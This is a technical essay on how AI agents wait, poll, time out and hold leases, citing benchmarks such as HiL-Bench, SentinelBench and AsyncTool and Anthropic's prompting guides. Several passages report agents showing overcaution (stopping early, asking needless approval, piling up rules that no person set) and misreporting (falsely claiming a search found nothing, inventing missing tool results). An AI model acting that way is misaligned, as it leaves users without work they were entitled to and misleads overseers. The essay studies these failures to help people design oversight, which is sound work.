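An agent can only report a blocker that it has noticed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026, has 300 tasks, each containing several real blockers. Half the tasks involve changing software and half involve writing database queries. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the time limit for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a query about "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California that names schools in the south.

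The benchmark includes only tasks with genuine blockers, meaning that models almost never solved them without asking (at most 5% of the time) and at least one model usually solved them when given all the answers. A language model plays the person the agent can ask, and it replies "irrelevant question" to any question that addresses no blocker.

The score penalises both silence and excessive questions. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. The benchmark combines them in a measure called Ask-F1:

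Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks one question and resolves one blocker has 20% recall and 100% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

All four models did far worse when they had to work out what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but it still fell from 90.7% solved with full information to 39.3% when it had to ask, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask, compared with 67% to 85% with full information.

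The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14.0% of the blockers in the database tasks and made assumptions about the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59.2% of them, but almost two-thirds of its questions addressed no blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate on the database tasks, but on the software tasks it found about a third of the blockers and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these figures describe early 2026. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding good questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

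Agents notice most blockers only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had the task description and couldn't inspect the database. If an overseer asks an agent at the start to list everything it will need from other people, the list will probably be short and incomplete, so the agent has to add wait records as it works.

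These results are better evidence about blockers that agents overlook than about blockers they invent. Every task had something missing, so an irrelevant question may have been a clumsy attempt to ask about a real gap. The simulated person also replied immediately, so needless questions caused no waiting. Because recall was low, an agent's failure to report a blocker is weak evidence that none exists.

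### Early stops, needless approvals and accumulated caution

Developers have also seen the opposite problem, where agents stop or ask when they could carry on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the model it released in November 2026, warns that the model sometimes ends a turn on a long task before the work is done. Its last message may list what remains, offer to continue, or cite an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The guide is advice to customers rather than a controlled study, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

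Early stops are more common when the model's effort setting, which controls how much it thinks and how many tokens it uses, is low or medium. For agents that stop early, Anthropic suggests adding an instruction that begins "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for". It recommends this instruction for any agentic work at low or medium effort.

The guide lists needless requests for approval separately from early stops. It groups them with holding back routine work and attributes both to accumulated caution. Anthropic's earlier *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* had put early stops and requests for permission already given under one heading. Separating them makes sense because an agent that asks for approval believes, or at least states, that it needs something from a person, while an agent that ends with "Shall I continue?" may not believe this.

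Caution might accumulate in the release agent's notes. If an upload fails in March, the agent might write "check with the manager before uploading". After finding a broken link in April, it might add "confirm all links with the web team". Each note would be sensible when written, but by summer the agent would need several people's consent for routine work, under rules that no person imposed.

The remedies in Anthropic's guide include adding text to the standing instructions, changing a tool's description, and removing lines from the instructions or from an agent's notes and rules. Removing lines addresses the release agent's problem most directly, as long as someone first checks where each line came from, because a note that records the manager's actual instruction has to stay. Anthropic also advises making such changes only in new conversations, because its servers may reject a request if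 earlier parts of the conversation have changed. In a conversation already under way, the new instruction belongs in the latest turn.

It is uncertain how far this advice carries over to other models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists unfinished long tasks or early stopping among the particular traits of Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, but not of Opus 5.5. It tells developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

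An instruction to keep going can also do harm. To stop an earlier model from planning too much, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests the wording "When you have enough information to act, act." The agents in HiL-Bench often acted as if they had enough information when they didn't, and this sentence would give them no reason to ask. The copy of the guide in jc-aiwiki's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also says that the agent should check its last paragraph before ending a turn and immediately do any work that the paragraph promises but the agent has not done.

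That advice works for "Next I'll draft the announcement", but the release agent might properly end its turn with "I'll publish once the tests pass and the manager approves", which is also a promise of future work. If the agent acted on that promise immediately, it would publish an untested version without consent. Under the guide, an agent may act without asking only if the step is reversible and follows from the original request, and a public release is hard to reverse. A developer could make the exception explicit by letting the agent end its turn when all the remaining work depends on open wait records, each with a source outside the agent's own notes.

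Some false blockers start with information that the harness supplies. The same copy advises against showing the model how many tokens it has left. If the harness must show the number, the copy advises developers to add that plenty of room remains and that the agent shouldn't stop or propose a new session because of it. Even if the number is accurate, the agent may be wrong to treat it as a reason to stop.

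### Checking the agent's account from outside

An overseer can usually tell from an agent's last message which error to look for. If the agent names a condition, the overseer should trace the condition to its source. If the agent lists remaining work without naming a condition, the overseer should tell it to continue. If the agent claims that the work is done, somebody has to check the work.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, written for its coding agent Claude Code, describes two ways to check automatically whether a task is complete. The user can set a goal, which a separate evaluator checks after every turn, and the agent continues until it meets the goal or the program ends a stalled run. The user can also supply a script that blocks the turn from ending until a test passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. Anthropic also recommends that the agent show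 evidence, such as a test's output, instead of asserting success.

These checks can interfere with a genuine wait. Suppose the script tests whether the new version is available for download. The release agent starts its 40-minute test run and tries to end its turn, but the script makes it continue. The agent has nothing useful to do, so it may check the server, rewrite its summary and try again, up to the eighth refusal. The script would work better if it also let the agent end its turn when there was an open wait record that the harness had verified.

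The agent remains the best source on what it is waiting for, why, and what it plans to do afterwards. Its answers are useful even when they rest on a false belief. If the release agent replies that it is waiting for a documentation sign-off because its checklist mentions one, it has described its reasoning correctly and told the overseer where to look. The overseer still needs to check the stated reason against the log.

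An agent's reports about whether the event it is waiting for will happen are unreliable, because it has only the information from its last tool call or message. Its reports of its own progress are also unreliable, and the overseer can judge progress better from the work itself.

Suppose the overseer asks the release agent for a status update at 10:30. The agent replies that it can't publish until the tests pass and the manager approves, that the tests are going well, and that the manager is reviewing the release. The overseer can use the first claim immediately because it matches the wait records. The second claim is right, since the test server shows that 600 of 800 tests have passed, but the agent last checked at 10:05 and couldn't have known. For the third claim, the approval form shows only that the request is in the manager's queue, and nobody has told the agent that a review has begun,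 so the overseer will have to ask the manager.

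## Choosing between sleeping, polling and event notices

When the release agent answered its overseer at 10:30, its information about the tests was 25 minutes old because nothing had prompted it to check again since 10:05. Even when a wait is genuine, someone has to decide what will prompt the next check. That decision affects how many resources the wait uses, how soon the agent reacts and how much an overseer can verify from outside.

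For the 40-minute test run, the main options are as follows:

| Method | What happens | Model use during the wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sleep | The agent sleeps for 45 minutes, then reads the result | None | If the tests fail after three minutes, nobody reacts for another 42 |
| Checks by the model | The agent sleeps briefly, reads the server's status and sleeps again | At least one request per check | The cost grows with the length of the wait |
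| Checks by the harness | A program reads the status every few seconds and wakes the agent when it changes | None until something changes | The program has to recognise the event |
| Event notice | The test server sends a message when the run ends, and the harness wakes the agent | None | If the message never arrives, the agent never wakes |

If an agent sleeps for a fixed time while tests run, an overseer can learn only its wake time from the log. If the agent polls instead, each check adds a log entry with a time and a result, so the overseer can tell how fresh the agent's information is. If it waits for an event notice, silence could mean that the tests are still running or that the notice was lost.

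### Checks by the model and by a program

SentinelBench, which Maldaner and colleagues released in June 2026, compares checks by the model with checks by a program. It has ten simulated web applications, such as an email client, a calendar and a share-trading site, with ten tasks in each. A script changes the application's contents over ten minutes. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report an event, such as a share price reaching $500. In 42 it also has to act, for example by opening each chat to look for an attachment that the sidebar doesn't show.

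In the remaining 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out. Without these tasks, an agent that always announced the event after nine and a half minutes would pass every task that required only watching. Such waits are also useful for testing a stall detector.

Some agents had a simple pausing tool, `sleep`. Others had `wait_for`, which takes a condition in ordinary language, such as "a new email to arrive", and a maximum time. The second tool works like this:

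1. It saves the text of the current page.
2. Once a second, it reads the page again and lists the passages that differ from the saved text.
3. It discards differences that it has already examined.
4. If any remain, it sends them to the model and asks whether they satisfy the condition.
5. It returns control to the agent when the answer is yes or the time runs out, and otherwise keeps watching.

The tool also reloads the page now and then, since some pages don't update themselves, and it limits its pace on pages that change constantly. It doesn't call the model while nothing changes.

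Maldaner and colleagues tried both tools with three models. They then repeated the test with the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on tasks stretched to as long as 40 minutes:

| GPT-5.4 | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wait_for`, up to 10 minutes | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| `sleep`, up to 10 minutes | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| `wait_for`, up to 40 minutes | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
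| `sleep`, up to 40 minutes | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

The cost difference comes mainly from pauses of only a few seconds. In the ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls with `sleep`, compared with 6 with `wait_for`. In the longer tasks, the cost of using `sleep` increased with the time until the event and reached $31.15 in one case. The cost of using `wait_for` stayed roughly level, apart from a few expensive runs.

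When GPT-5.4 gave up early while waiting with `sleep`, it sometimes ended the task by reporting that it had looked for the event and not found it, as if the user had asked it to look only once. Frequent checks may make giving up early more likely, because the model has to decide after each one whether to continue. An agent with a 1% chance of wrongly giving up at each check would have a 39% chance of doing so within 50 checks.

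In the ten-minute runs, GPT-5.4 with `wait_for` passed five more of the tasks in which nothing happened and six more of those that required only watching, but four fewer of those that required action. One likely reason for the drop is that the tool monitors only the open page, where an attachment in an unopened chat never appears.

Reactions with `wait_for` were about 9 seconds slower in the shorter tasks and 16 seconds slower in the longer ones, which is a small drawback. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5:9b, reacted faster with `wait_for`, though the choice of tool hardly changed how often they succeeded. A gap in success rate of seven tasks in a hundred could also be partly luck. The evidence for the saving is stronger, since `wait_for` was cheaper with all three models.

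Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the events is artificial. They timed each awaited event at random, between 10 and 600 seconds after the start. Real events have patterns that an agent could use. For example, a test run takes about as long as the last one, and managers rarely approve requests at midnight. Most of the simulated events also left a lasting trace, such as an email that stayed in the inbox. Infrequent checks would do worse if the agent had to buy a share during a brief dip in its price.

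### How often to check

If the agent or harness has to check repeatedly, the best interval balances the cost of checking against the cost of noticing late. Let s be the number of seconds between checks, T the expected wait in seconds, c the cost of one check and d the cost of each second of delay. There will be about T/s checks. If the event is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, the agent notices it s/2 seconds late on average, so the total cost is

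cT/s + ds/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −cT/s² + d/2, equals zero, which gives

s = √(2cT/d)

Suppose a check by the model costs $0.05, the expected wait is an hour and each second of delay costs $0.001. Checking every 10 minutes then costs the least. The agent makes six checks for $0.30 and notices the event five minutes late on average, which costs another $0.30. If it checked every five seconds, as some agents in SentinelBench did, it would spend $36 on 720 checks. A single check after an hour would cost $1.85, mostly for the delay.

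Rough estimates are enough. Halving or doubling the 600-second interval raises the total cost only from $0.60 to $0.75. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the wait, so overestimating the wait by a factor of four only doubles the interval the agent chooses.

Cheaper checks can be run more often and lower the total cost. For a 40-minute test run with the same cost of delay, the best interval for checks by the model is about eight minutes, for a total of about $0.49. If the harness can read the server's status for a hundredth of a cent, the best interval is 22 seconds, for a total of about $0.02. The harness would detect the result about 11 seconds late on average, compared with about four minutes for the model.

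The formula assumes every check takes the same amount of compute, so it favours checking by the model slightly too much. Each check by the model lengthens the conversation that the model has to read at the next one. The harness can limit this growth by leaving out old checks that found nothing.

### When to lengthen the interval

A constant polling interval is best when the time already spent waiting doesn't help predict the time that remains. A test run is different because the remaining time shrinks as the run proceeds. If previous runs took between 38 and 42 minutes, the agent should sleep for 38 minutes and then check about every 110 seconds, which is the interval the formula gives for an average remaining wait of two minutes. While the agent sleeps, the harness can check for an early failure.

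When an agent is waiting for an approval, the expected remaining time often grows as the wait goes on. A manager who hasn't replied after ten minutes may be in a meeting, and one who hasn't replied by evening probably won't until morning. The agent should therefore check less often over time. A common method is exponential backoff, which doubles the interval after each check. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes this in the company's Hermes agent. If the user sets no interval, Hermes starts at one minute and backs off to two, four and eight minutes, up to a maximum of 15, while the agent's replies stay the same. When a reply changes, the interval returns to one minute.

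Backoff also suits waits whose length nobody can estimate. If the first wait is one minute, six checks cover an hour and ten cover 17 hours. But the agent can notice the event late, by up to about as long as it had already waited. Without a ceiling on the interval, checks would fall 31 and 63 minutes after the start, so a test result that arrived at 40 minutes would go unnoticed for 23 minutes. With the Hermes ceiling, the agent would check at 45 minutes and find the result five minutes late.

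Doubling the polling interval also lengthens it faster than the formula supports. Even if the expected remaining time grew in proportion to the time already spent, a wait four times as long would justify an interval only twice as long. Capping the interval partly corrects for this.

Resetting the interval when the agent's reply changes is a little risky, because a model can describe the same situation in new words. If the comparison is literal, "still waiting for approval" followed by "no approval yet" would send the agent back to checking every minute. Comparing the status of the approval form itself would be safer. A separate time limit is also needed, because none of these schedules determines when to abandon the wait.

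### How well models keep track of time

Some harnesses let the model choose its own polling interval. When a user asks Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat a check without giving an interval, the model picks a delay of one minute to one hour after each check. For example, it chooses short delays while a build is finishing and long ones when nothing is pending. Claude Code prints each delay and the model's reason for it, so an overseer can spot a poor choice.

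A model has to infer elapsed time from what it reads. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, do this. After finishing 23 tasks, the agents estimated how long each had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see timestamps and other clues in its log. Without these clues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, mostly because of short quiz questions, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. When the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, their estimates were almost exact.

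On 222 tasks, the agents' forecasts of their own working time were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Errors of that size would be tolerable for setting a polling interval, but the response time of a test server or a manager may be harder to predict than the agents' own working time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, notes that models have no basis in experience for estimating how long a tool or a person will take to respond. The harness can provide that basis by showing the agent how long previous test runs and approvals took.

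Without such help, an agent's estimate of elapsed time can be far off. In Garikaparthi's results from older models, GPT-4o gave its working time as 30 seconds on multi-step tasks that had taken ten minutes.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before looking at the clock and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that has to act at a particular time therefore needs a timer in the harness, because it may not look at a clock while it is thinking.

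A requested working time can cause needless waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 14 the agent had apparently finished and then slept. In another 74 it had gone back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Requests for more time rarely led to better results. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but nearly two-thirds of the tasks had the same score at both lengths.

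An overseer who traced one of these sleeps to its source would find that the user had told the agent to work for the full period. The user presumably wanted more work, not a pause. An instruction such as "Take up to an hour, and stop when you have finished" would give the agent no reason to sleep.

Agents also have to judge when earlier information is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which some time passed before the user's last question. People had judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already knew. Without timestamps, the models agreed with these judgments at about the chance rate, 50% on the measure used, and no model reached 65% even with timestamps. Better instructions did little for most models, but further training showed more promise.

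Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, showing an agent the time doesn't ensure that the agent will take it into account. The harness can help by setting a maximum age for each kind of information. For example, it could mark the test status as out of date after five minutes but treat the release policy as current until somebody edits the file.

### Doing other work during a wait

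An agent that doesn't have to keep checking the time can work on something else. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once. One task might be to compare two files and rename one, and another to find a social-media post and comment on it. Tool results arrived late, so a model could switch to another task while it waited. It passed only if it completed every task.

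GPT-4.1 did best, passing 38% of the 712 sets. The models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the experiment shows how delays cause errors. Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing value. Some also forgot one of the tasks or used one task's tool for another.

The delay itself seems to cause much of the drop in performance. Llama 3.3 70B completed 21% of the task pairs when results came back immediately, but only 9% when they came late. Longer delays usually lowered scores further. GPT-4.1's overall score fell from 38% to 26% when every result took two turns to arrive, though Qwen-Max's rose from 26% to 31%.

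GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks, 49% of the pairs and 32% of the sets of three. If each task had succeeded or failed independently, it would have completed about 45% of the pairs and 30% of the sets of three. The lower rates for larger sets may therefore reflect the extra chances to fail more than any added difficulty in switching between tasks.

Some small models switched tasks often and still failed most of them because they lost track of which results they were waiting for. A wait record can track these for the agent. If the release agent's record lists publication as blocked by the test run, the harness can reject the publish command until the result arrives. In the meantime, the agent can draft the announcement without the risk that it will assume the tests passed and publish.

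Delays in AsyncTool last for a number of turns rather than minutes or hours, so the test shows whether a model can keep several tasks separate, but not whether it would return to a waiting task at the right time.

### What wakes an always-on agent

Companies now offer "always-on" agents, which run indefinitely on behalf of their users. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep. When an event wakes it, it does some work, saves what it will need later and goes back to sleep. The event might be a message from the user, a scheduled time, the end of a background job or a webhook (a message one web service sends to another when something happens).

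Anthropic advises developers to have each source of events add them to an inbox, a stored list from which a separate program starts the agent's runs. If sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox records the status of each event and can remove duplicates. If the test server sent the same result twice, removing the duplicate would help prevent the release agent from trying to publish twice.

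For scheduled events, the harness tracks the time. In Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, the agent supplies an instruction and a schedule, and the harness puts the instruction back into the agent's loop when it is due. The agent then decides how to carry it out. For events with no fixed time, Anthropic (2026) added a tool called Monitor to Claude Code. The tool runs a watching program in the background and passes each event to the agent as a new message, so the agent doesn't have to sleep in a loop.

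Some harnesses lack such features. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with agents at an X-ray research facility. It notes that Pi, an open-source harness, documents no built-in way to leave a tool running and check on it later. Developers have to connect a separate job service or write their own tools to submit and check jobs.

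Turn-based agents also can't react to anything while the model is thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model run at once and share memory, so one can watch for events while another reasons. The system worked with existing Qwen models on video, games and system monitoring, without special training. It would help an agent that has to respond within seconds, but a 40-minute test run doesn't need it.

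Wakeups can fail for ordinary reasons. Scheduled tasks that run locally in Anthropic's desktop app start only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so a closed laptop can delay a release. Cloud tasks avoid this problem and can also start in response to GitHub events. An agent may also fail to schedule its next wakeup. If Claude Code finishes a check without scheduling another or ending the loop, the harness schedules one for about 20 minutes later, according to Anthropic's documentation.

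An action can run on schedule and still not have the intended effect. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents that control physical devices, and 15 of the tasks had timing requirements. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of these tasks, and Codex did so in 8, whether it used GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often submitted a scheduled series of actions, but the device was not in the required state when the time came. An agent that schedules an action should therefore also schedule a later check of the result.

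The best arrangement for the release agent is probably an event notice, with occasional checks by the harness as a backup. The checks can be infrequent because their delay matters only when a notice fails to arrive. If a share p of notices fail, the delay term in the formula becomes pds/2 and the best interval becomes √(2cT/(pd)). If one notice in a hundred fails, the best interval is ten times as long as before. The harness would check the test server about every three and a half minutes instead of every 22 seconds, and a lost notice would delay the release by less than four minutes.

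## Setting timeouts and leases

Regular checks can show that the release agent's tests are still running, but a timeout is needed to define how long is too long. When the timeout expires, the agent or its harness does something else, such as checking whether the test server still works. A lease sets the same kind of limit on an agent's claim to a task. If nobody renews the lease before it expires, another agent may take over the task.

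### Choosing a timeout from past durations

The usual method is to base a timeout on how long earlier waits took. According to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, then set the limit at the time within which 99.9% of past requests finished (the 99.9th percentile). If that time is close to the typical one, they add a margin, because a small slowdown could otherwise make many requests time out at once.

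If the limit is too short, the agent gives up on work that was about to finish (false expiry). If it is too long, the agent keeps waiting for work that has already failed (late discovery). For a test run, the average loss in minutes is roughly

q(t) × c + h × t

where t is the limit, q(t) is the share of healthy runs that take longer than t, c is the time lost to a false expiry, and h is the share of runs that hang.

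Suppose 99% of the release agent's healthy test runs finish within 44 minutes and 99.9% within 52, and one run in a hundred hangs. If the harness kills a run at the limit and starts another, a false expiry costs about 40 minutes. The average losses per run are then:

| Limit | Loss from false expiry | Loss from late discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 minutes | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 52 minutes | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
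| 60 minutes | under 0.04 | 0.60 | about 0.6 |
| 120 minutes | almost none | 1.20 | 1.2 |

The 60-minute limit in the agent's wait record is nearly as good as the best one here. However, when that limit passes, the harness only checks on the run and notifies the overseer, without killing it. If a false alarm wastes one minute of the overseer's time instead of 40 minutes of testing, the 44-minute limit does best, with an average loss of 0.45 minutes. A harness can therefore use an early limit for a harmless check and a later one for anything that destroys work.

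Estimating a 0.1% rate takes at least a thousand past runs, and an agent has far fewer approvals than that. If the manager has approved 19 releases and works as before, the next approval has a one-in-20 chance of taking longer than all of them, which would raise a false alarm even if the limit were set at the slowest approval on record. The harness should also count only the manager's working hours, since a request sent on Friday evening would otherwise look badly overdue by Saturday.

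If the harness kills every run at 44 minutes, its records will contain no run longer than that, and a limit calculated from them will gradually fall. The harness should mark killed runs as unfinished instead of recording 44 minutes as their duration. The timer also has to start at the same point as the recorded durations. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a 20-millisecond timeout that worked well except just after new software went live. The timer included the time to set up a secure connection, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds. An agent would have the same trouble if its timer included the time a test run spent queuing but its records didn't.

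### When an expired timeout is wrong about the work

An expired timeout shows only that no answer came in time. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that the request may still have taken effect, and recommends designing services so that repeating a request is harmless. For example, a client can attach a unique token to a request so that the server can recognise a second copy and avoid doing the work twice.

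When Joshi's harness, Crewroom, wrongly reported a three-second timeout, the command held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds in all. That was a single test, but Joshi saw a similar fault in all three attempts to interrupt a 30-second command with Ctrl-C. Each time, Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command, which then ran to the end. Joshi's rule is that the harness must report an overdue command's true state, whether it kills the command or moves it to the background. If the harness can't establish what happened, it should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that the model must check before repeating the action.

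Calls to the model need time limits too. Joshi recommends two limits on silence instead of a single short one, because some models reason for minutes without sending anything. One limit covers the time before the first data arrives, the other covers gaps between later pieces, and both should be longer for slower models. The harness may then wait three to five minutes on a silent connection before it first reconnects. A separate deadline, counted from the first failure, covers the whole series of failures. Joshi suggests about ten minutes for this deadline when a person is watching and an hour or more when nobody is.

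Setting two limits on the same wait can also mislead the overseer about when it will end. When Joshi made a simulated model provider return an overload error for every request, Crewroom displayed a stop time ten minutes after the start. It stopped after about 260 seconds because it had reached a separate limit on the number of retry rounds. A harness with several limits has to display the one that will end the wait first.

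### Approval requests without a time limit

Of the five other harnesses whose handling of approval requests Joshi could observe, four wait indefinitely. Waiting is reasonable because a harness that lets a request expire and treats silence as a refusal makes the decision for the person. Joshi also describes a compromise in which the request never expires but the person gets one reminder. When a schedule or another program started the work and nobody is present to answer, Joshi would have the harness refuse the action immediately and give the reason.

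A time limit on an approval needn't decide the answer, though. In an example from DBOS, which makes software that stores a program's progress in a database, an agent waits for approval up to a set time. If nobody answers by then, the agent's status becomes "denied", just as it would if a person refused, so an overseer can't tell which happened. With a separate status such as "no answer yet", the time limit could raise an alarm while the request stayed open.

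Joshi's paper is one builder's account. The four-in-five figure comes from Joshi's notes on harnesses whose versions and dates Joshi did not record, and only Joshi scored the Crewroom tests. Joshi is at least candid about the results, reporting that Crewroom failed 14 of the 30 items on Joshi's own checklist, passed 11 and was not tested on the other five.

### Why nested retries multiply

In the overload test, Crewroom sent 18 requests because two retry limits multiplied. The code that sends requests tried three times before reporting a failure, and the code that runs the agent's turn repeated this for six rounds. Each limit is reasonable alone. The person watching couldn't see the total, because the counter on the screen restarted in each round and never went past "2 of 10", and the log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts".

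In a more extreme case from the Amazon Builders' Library, a request passes through five layers of software and each layer makes three attempts. A database at the bottom that is already failing, probably from overload, then receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load.

An agent adds a layer of retries that no programmer wrote, because a model that reads an error message may call the tool again. Suppose a tool makes up to 18 requests before it reports a failure, as Crewroom did. If the model then calls the tool three more times, the service receives up to 72 requests. Waiting times also multiply. If each of the 18 requests can go five minutes without a response, the tool may take 90 minutes to fail once.

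Amazon generally retries in only one layer. It also limits retries with a token bucket, a small allowance that each retry uses up. Once the allowance is gone, retries can happen only at a fixed slow rate. Crewroom limits the total time and the number of attempts spent on a series of failures, and ends the series when either runs out. Both approaches depend on the model knowing what has already happened. An error such as "the service is overloaded; 18 attempts over four minutes failed" gives it a reason not to start again, whereas "request failed" does not.

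Some failures don't justify a retry. A rejected password will still be wrong a minute later, so Crewroom never retries authentication errors. An overloaded server may recover, but clients that all retry at the same moment could overload it again. Amazon's engineers therefore add a random delay, called jitter, to each retry. A company with many agents should do the same for scheduled wakeups, or the agents will all call the same service on the hour.

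### How leases work

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. Their example is a workstation that repeatedly runs the same program:

1. **Grant.** The workstation fetches the program file and receives a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server accepts no change to the file without the workstation's consent.
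2. **Use.** If the workstation needs the file again five seconds later, it uses its local copy without contacting the server.
3. **Renewal.** After ten seconds, the workstation has to extend the lease before using the copy again. If the file has changed, it receives the new version.
4. **Expiry.** When somebody wants to install a new version, the server requests consent from every workstation with a lease. If one of them is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.

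If a workstation crashes while holding a lease, it can delay others by at most one term, whereas a permanent lock could block a change to the file forever. The lease expires without anyone having to find out whether the workstation has crashed. The server also grants no new leases on a file while a change is waiting, because a steady stream of new readers could otherwise delay the change indefinitely.

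Leases depend on clocks because both the server and the workstation have to measure the term. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may keep using a lease that has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The server can send the term as a duration, so the clocks don't have to show the same time, but neither can drift by more than a known amount. The workstation should treat its term as slightly shorter than the server's to allow for the message's travel time and any difference between the clocks.

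The best lease term balances renewal traffic against the delay after a failure. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file R times a second with a lease of t seconds generates 1/(1 + Rt) of the checking traffic it would generate without leases. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to about 10%. A 30-second lease would cut it to about 4%, a small further gain, but would triple the delay after a crash. They judged about ten seconds to be a good choice for their system.

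For an agent, the lease usually covers a task instead of a file and is meant to stop two agents from doing the same work. A renewal uses very few resources compared with a model call, so renewal traffic hardly matters. The term mainly depends on how long a task can sit idle after an agent crashes and how often a working agent will fail to renew in time. If an agent can renew only between steps, the term has to be longer than almost all of its steps, and some steps take many minutes.

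### Fencing tokens

A lease can run out while its holder is still working. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lease, pauses for longer than the term, and carries on as if it still held the lease. Its next write may damage the new holder's work. At the time, garbage collection sometimes paused programs for minutes. An agent pauses similarly whenever it waits for its model's output.

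Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up by at least one each time somebody takes the lease. The holder attaches it to every write, and the storage system refuses any write whose token is lower than one it has already seen. With two agents, A and B, it works like this:

1. At 10:00, agent A takes a task with a two-minute lease and token 33. It begins a model call that will last five minutes.
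2. At 10:02, the lease runs out.
3. At 10:03, agent B takes the task with token 34 and writes its first changes to the shared release notes.
4. At 10:05, agent A's model call ends, and agent A tries to write its own version of the notes with token 33.
5. The storage system has already accepted a write with token 34, so it refuses agent A's.

It isn't enough for Agent A to check the time just before writing. Joshi lists this check as one way to stop two copies of a harness from writing to the same log, but Kleppmann shows that the program may pause between the check and the write, or the network may deliver the write late. In one incident at GitHub, the network held messages back for about 90 seconds. The documentation of etcd, a data store that offers leases, describes the same fault and includes two small programs that reproduce it and its repair.

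In this example, if agent B had read the notes but not yet written anything, the storage system would not have received token 34 and would have accepted agent A's late write. A new lease holder should therefore register its token with the storage system before it reads the state of the work.

Fencing also requires the system that receives the write to check tokens, and many systems that agents act on don't. An email server will send an announcement whichever token the agent holds. The harness can put its own check in front of such tools, but a small gap remains between the check and the action. For publication, the company could use a package registry that refuses a second upload of the same version number. This prevents duplicates but doesn't ensure that the right agent published.

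Whether fencing is worth the effort depends on how much harm results when two agents claim the same task. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent duplicate work from locks that protect correctness. If two agents research the same question, the company pays twice but nothing breaks, so a simple lease is enough. If two agents edit the same customer's account, the company also needs fencing tokens. The lease provides liveness, because work can continue after a crash, and the token provides safety even when the lease's timing assumptions fail.

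### What should count as a reason to renew

Once an agent holds a lease, somebody or something has to renew it, and both obvious choices have a flaw.

The harness can renew an agent's claim automatically while the agent's process is running. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, shuts down idle ones after roughly 70 to 140 seconds. Its `keepAlive()` function prevents this by sending a regular heartbeat that resets the timer. This protects an agent during a slow model call. But if the release agent spent all night reformatting the same documentation, the heartbeat would continue and the agent would keep its claim.

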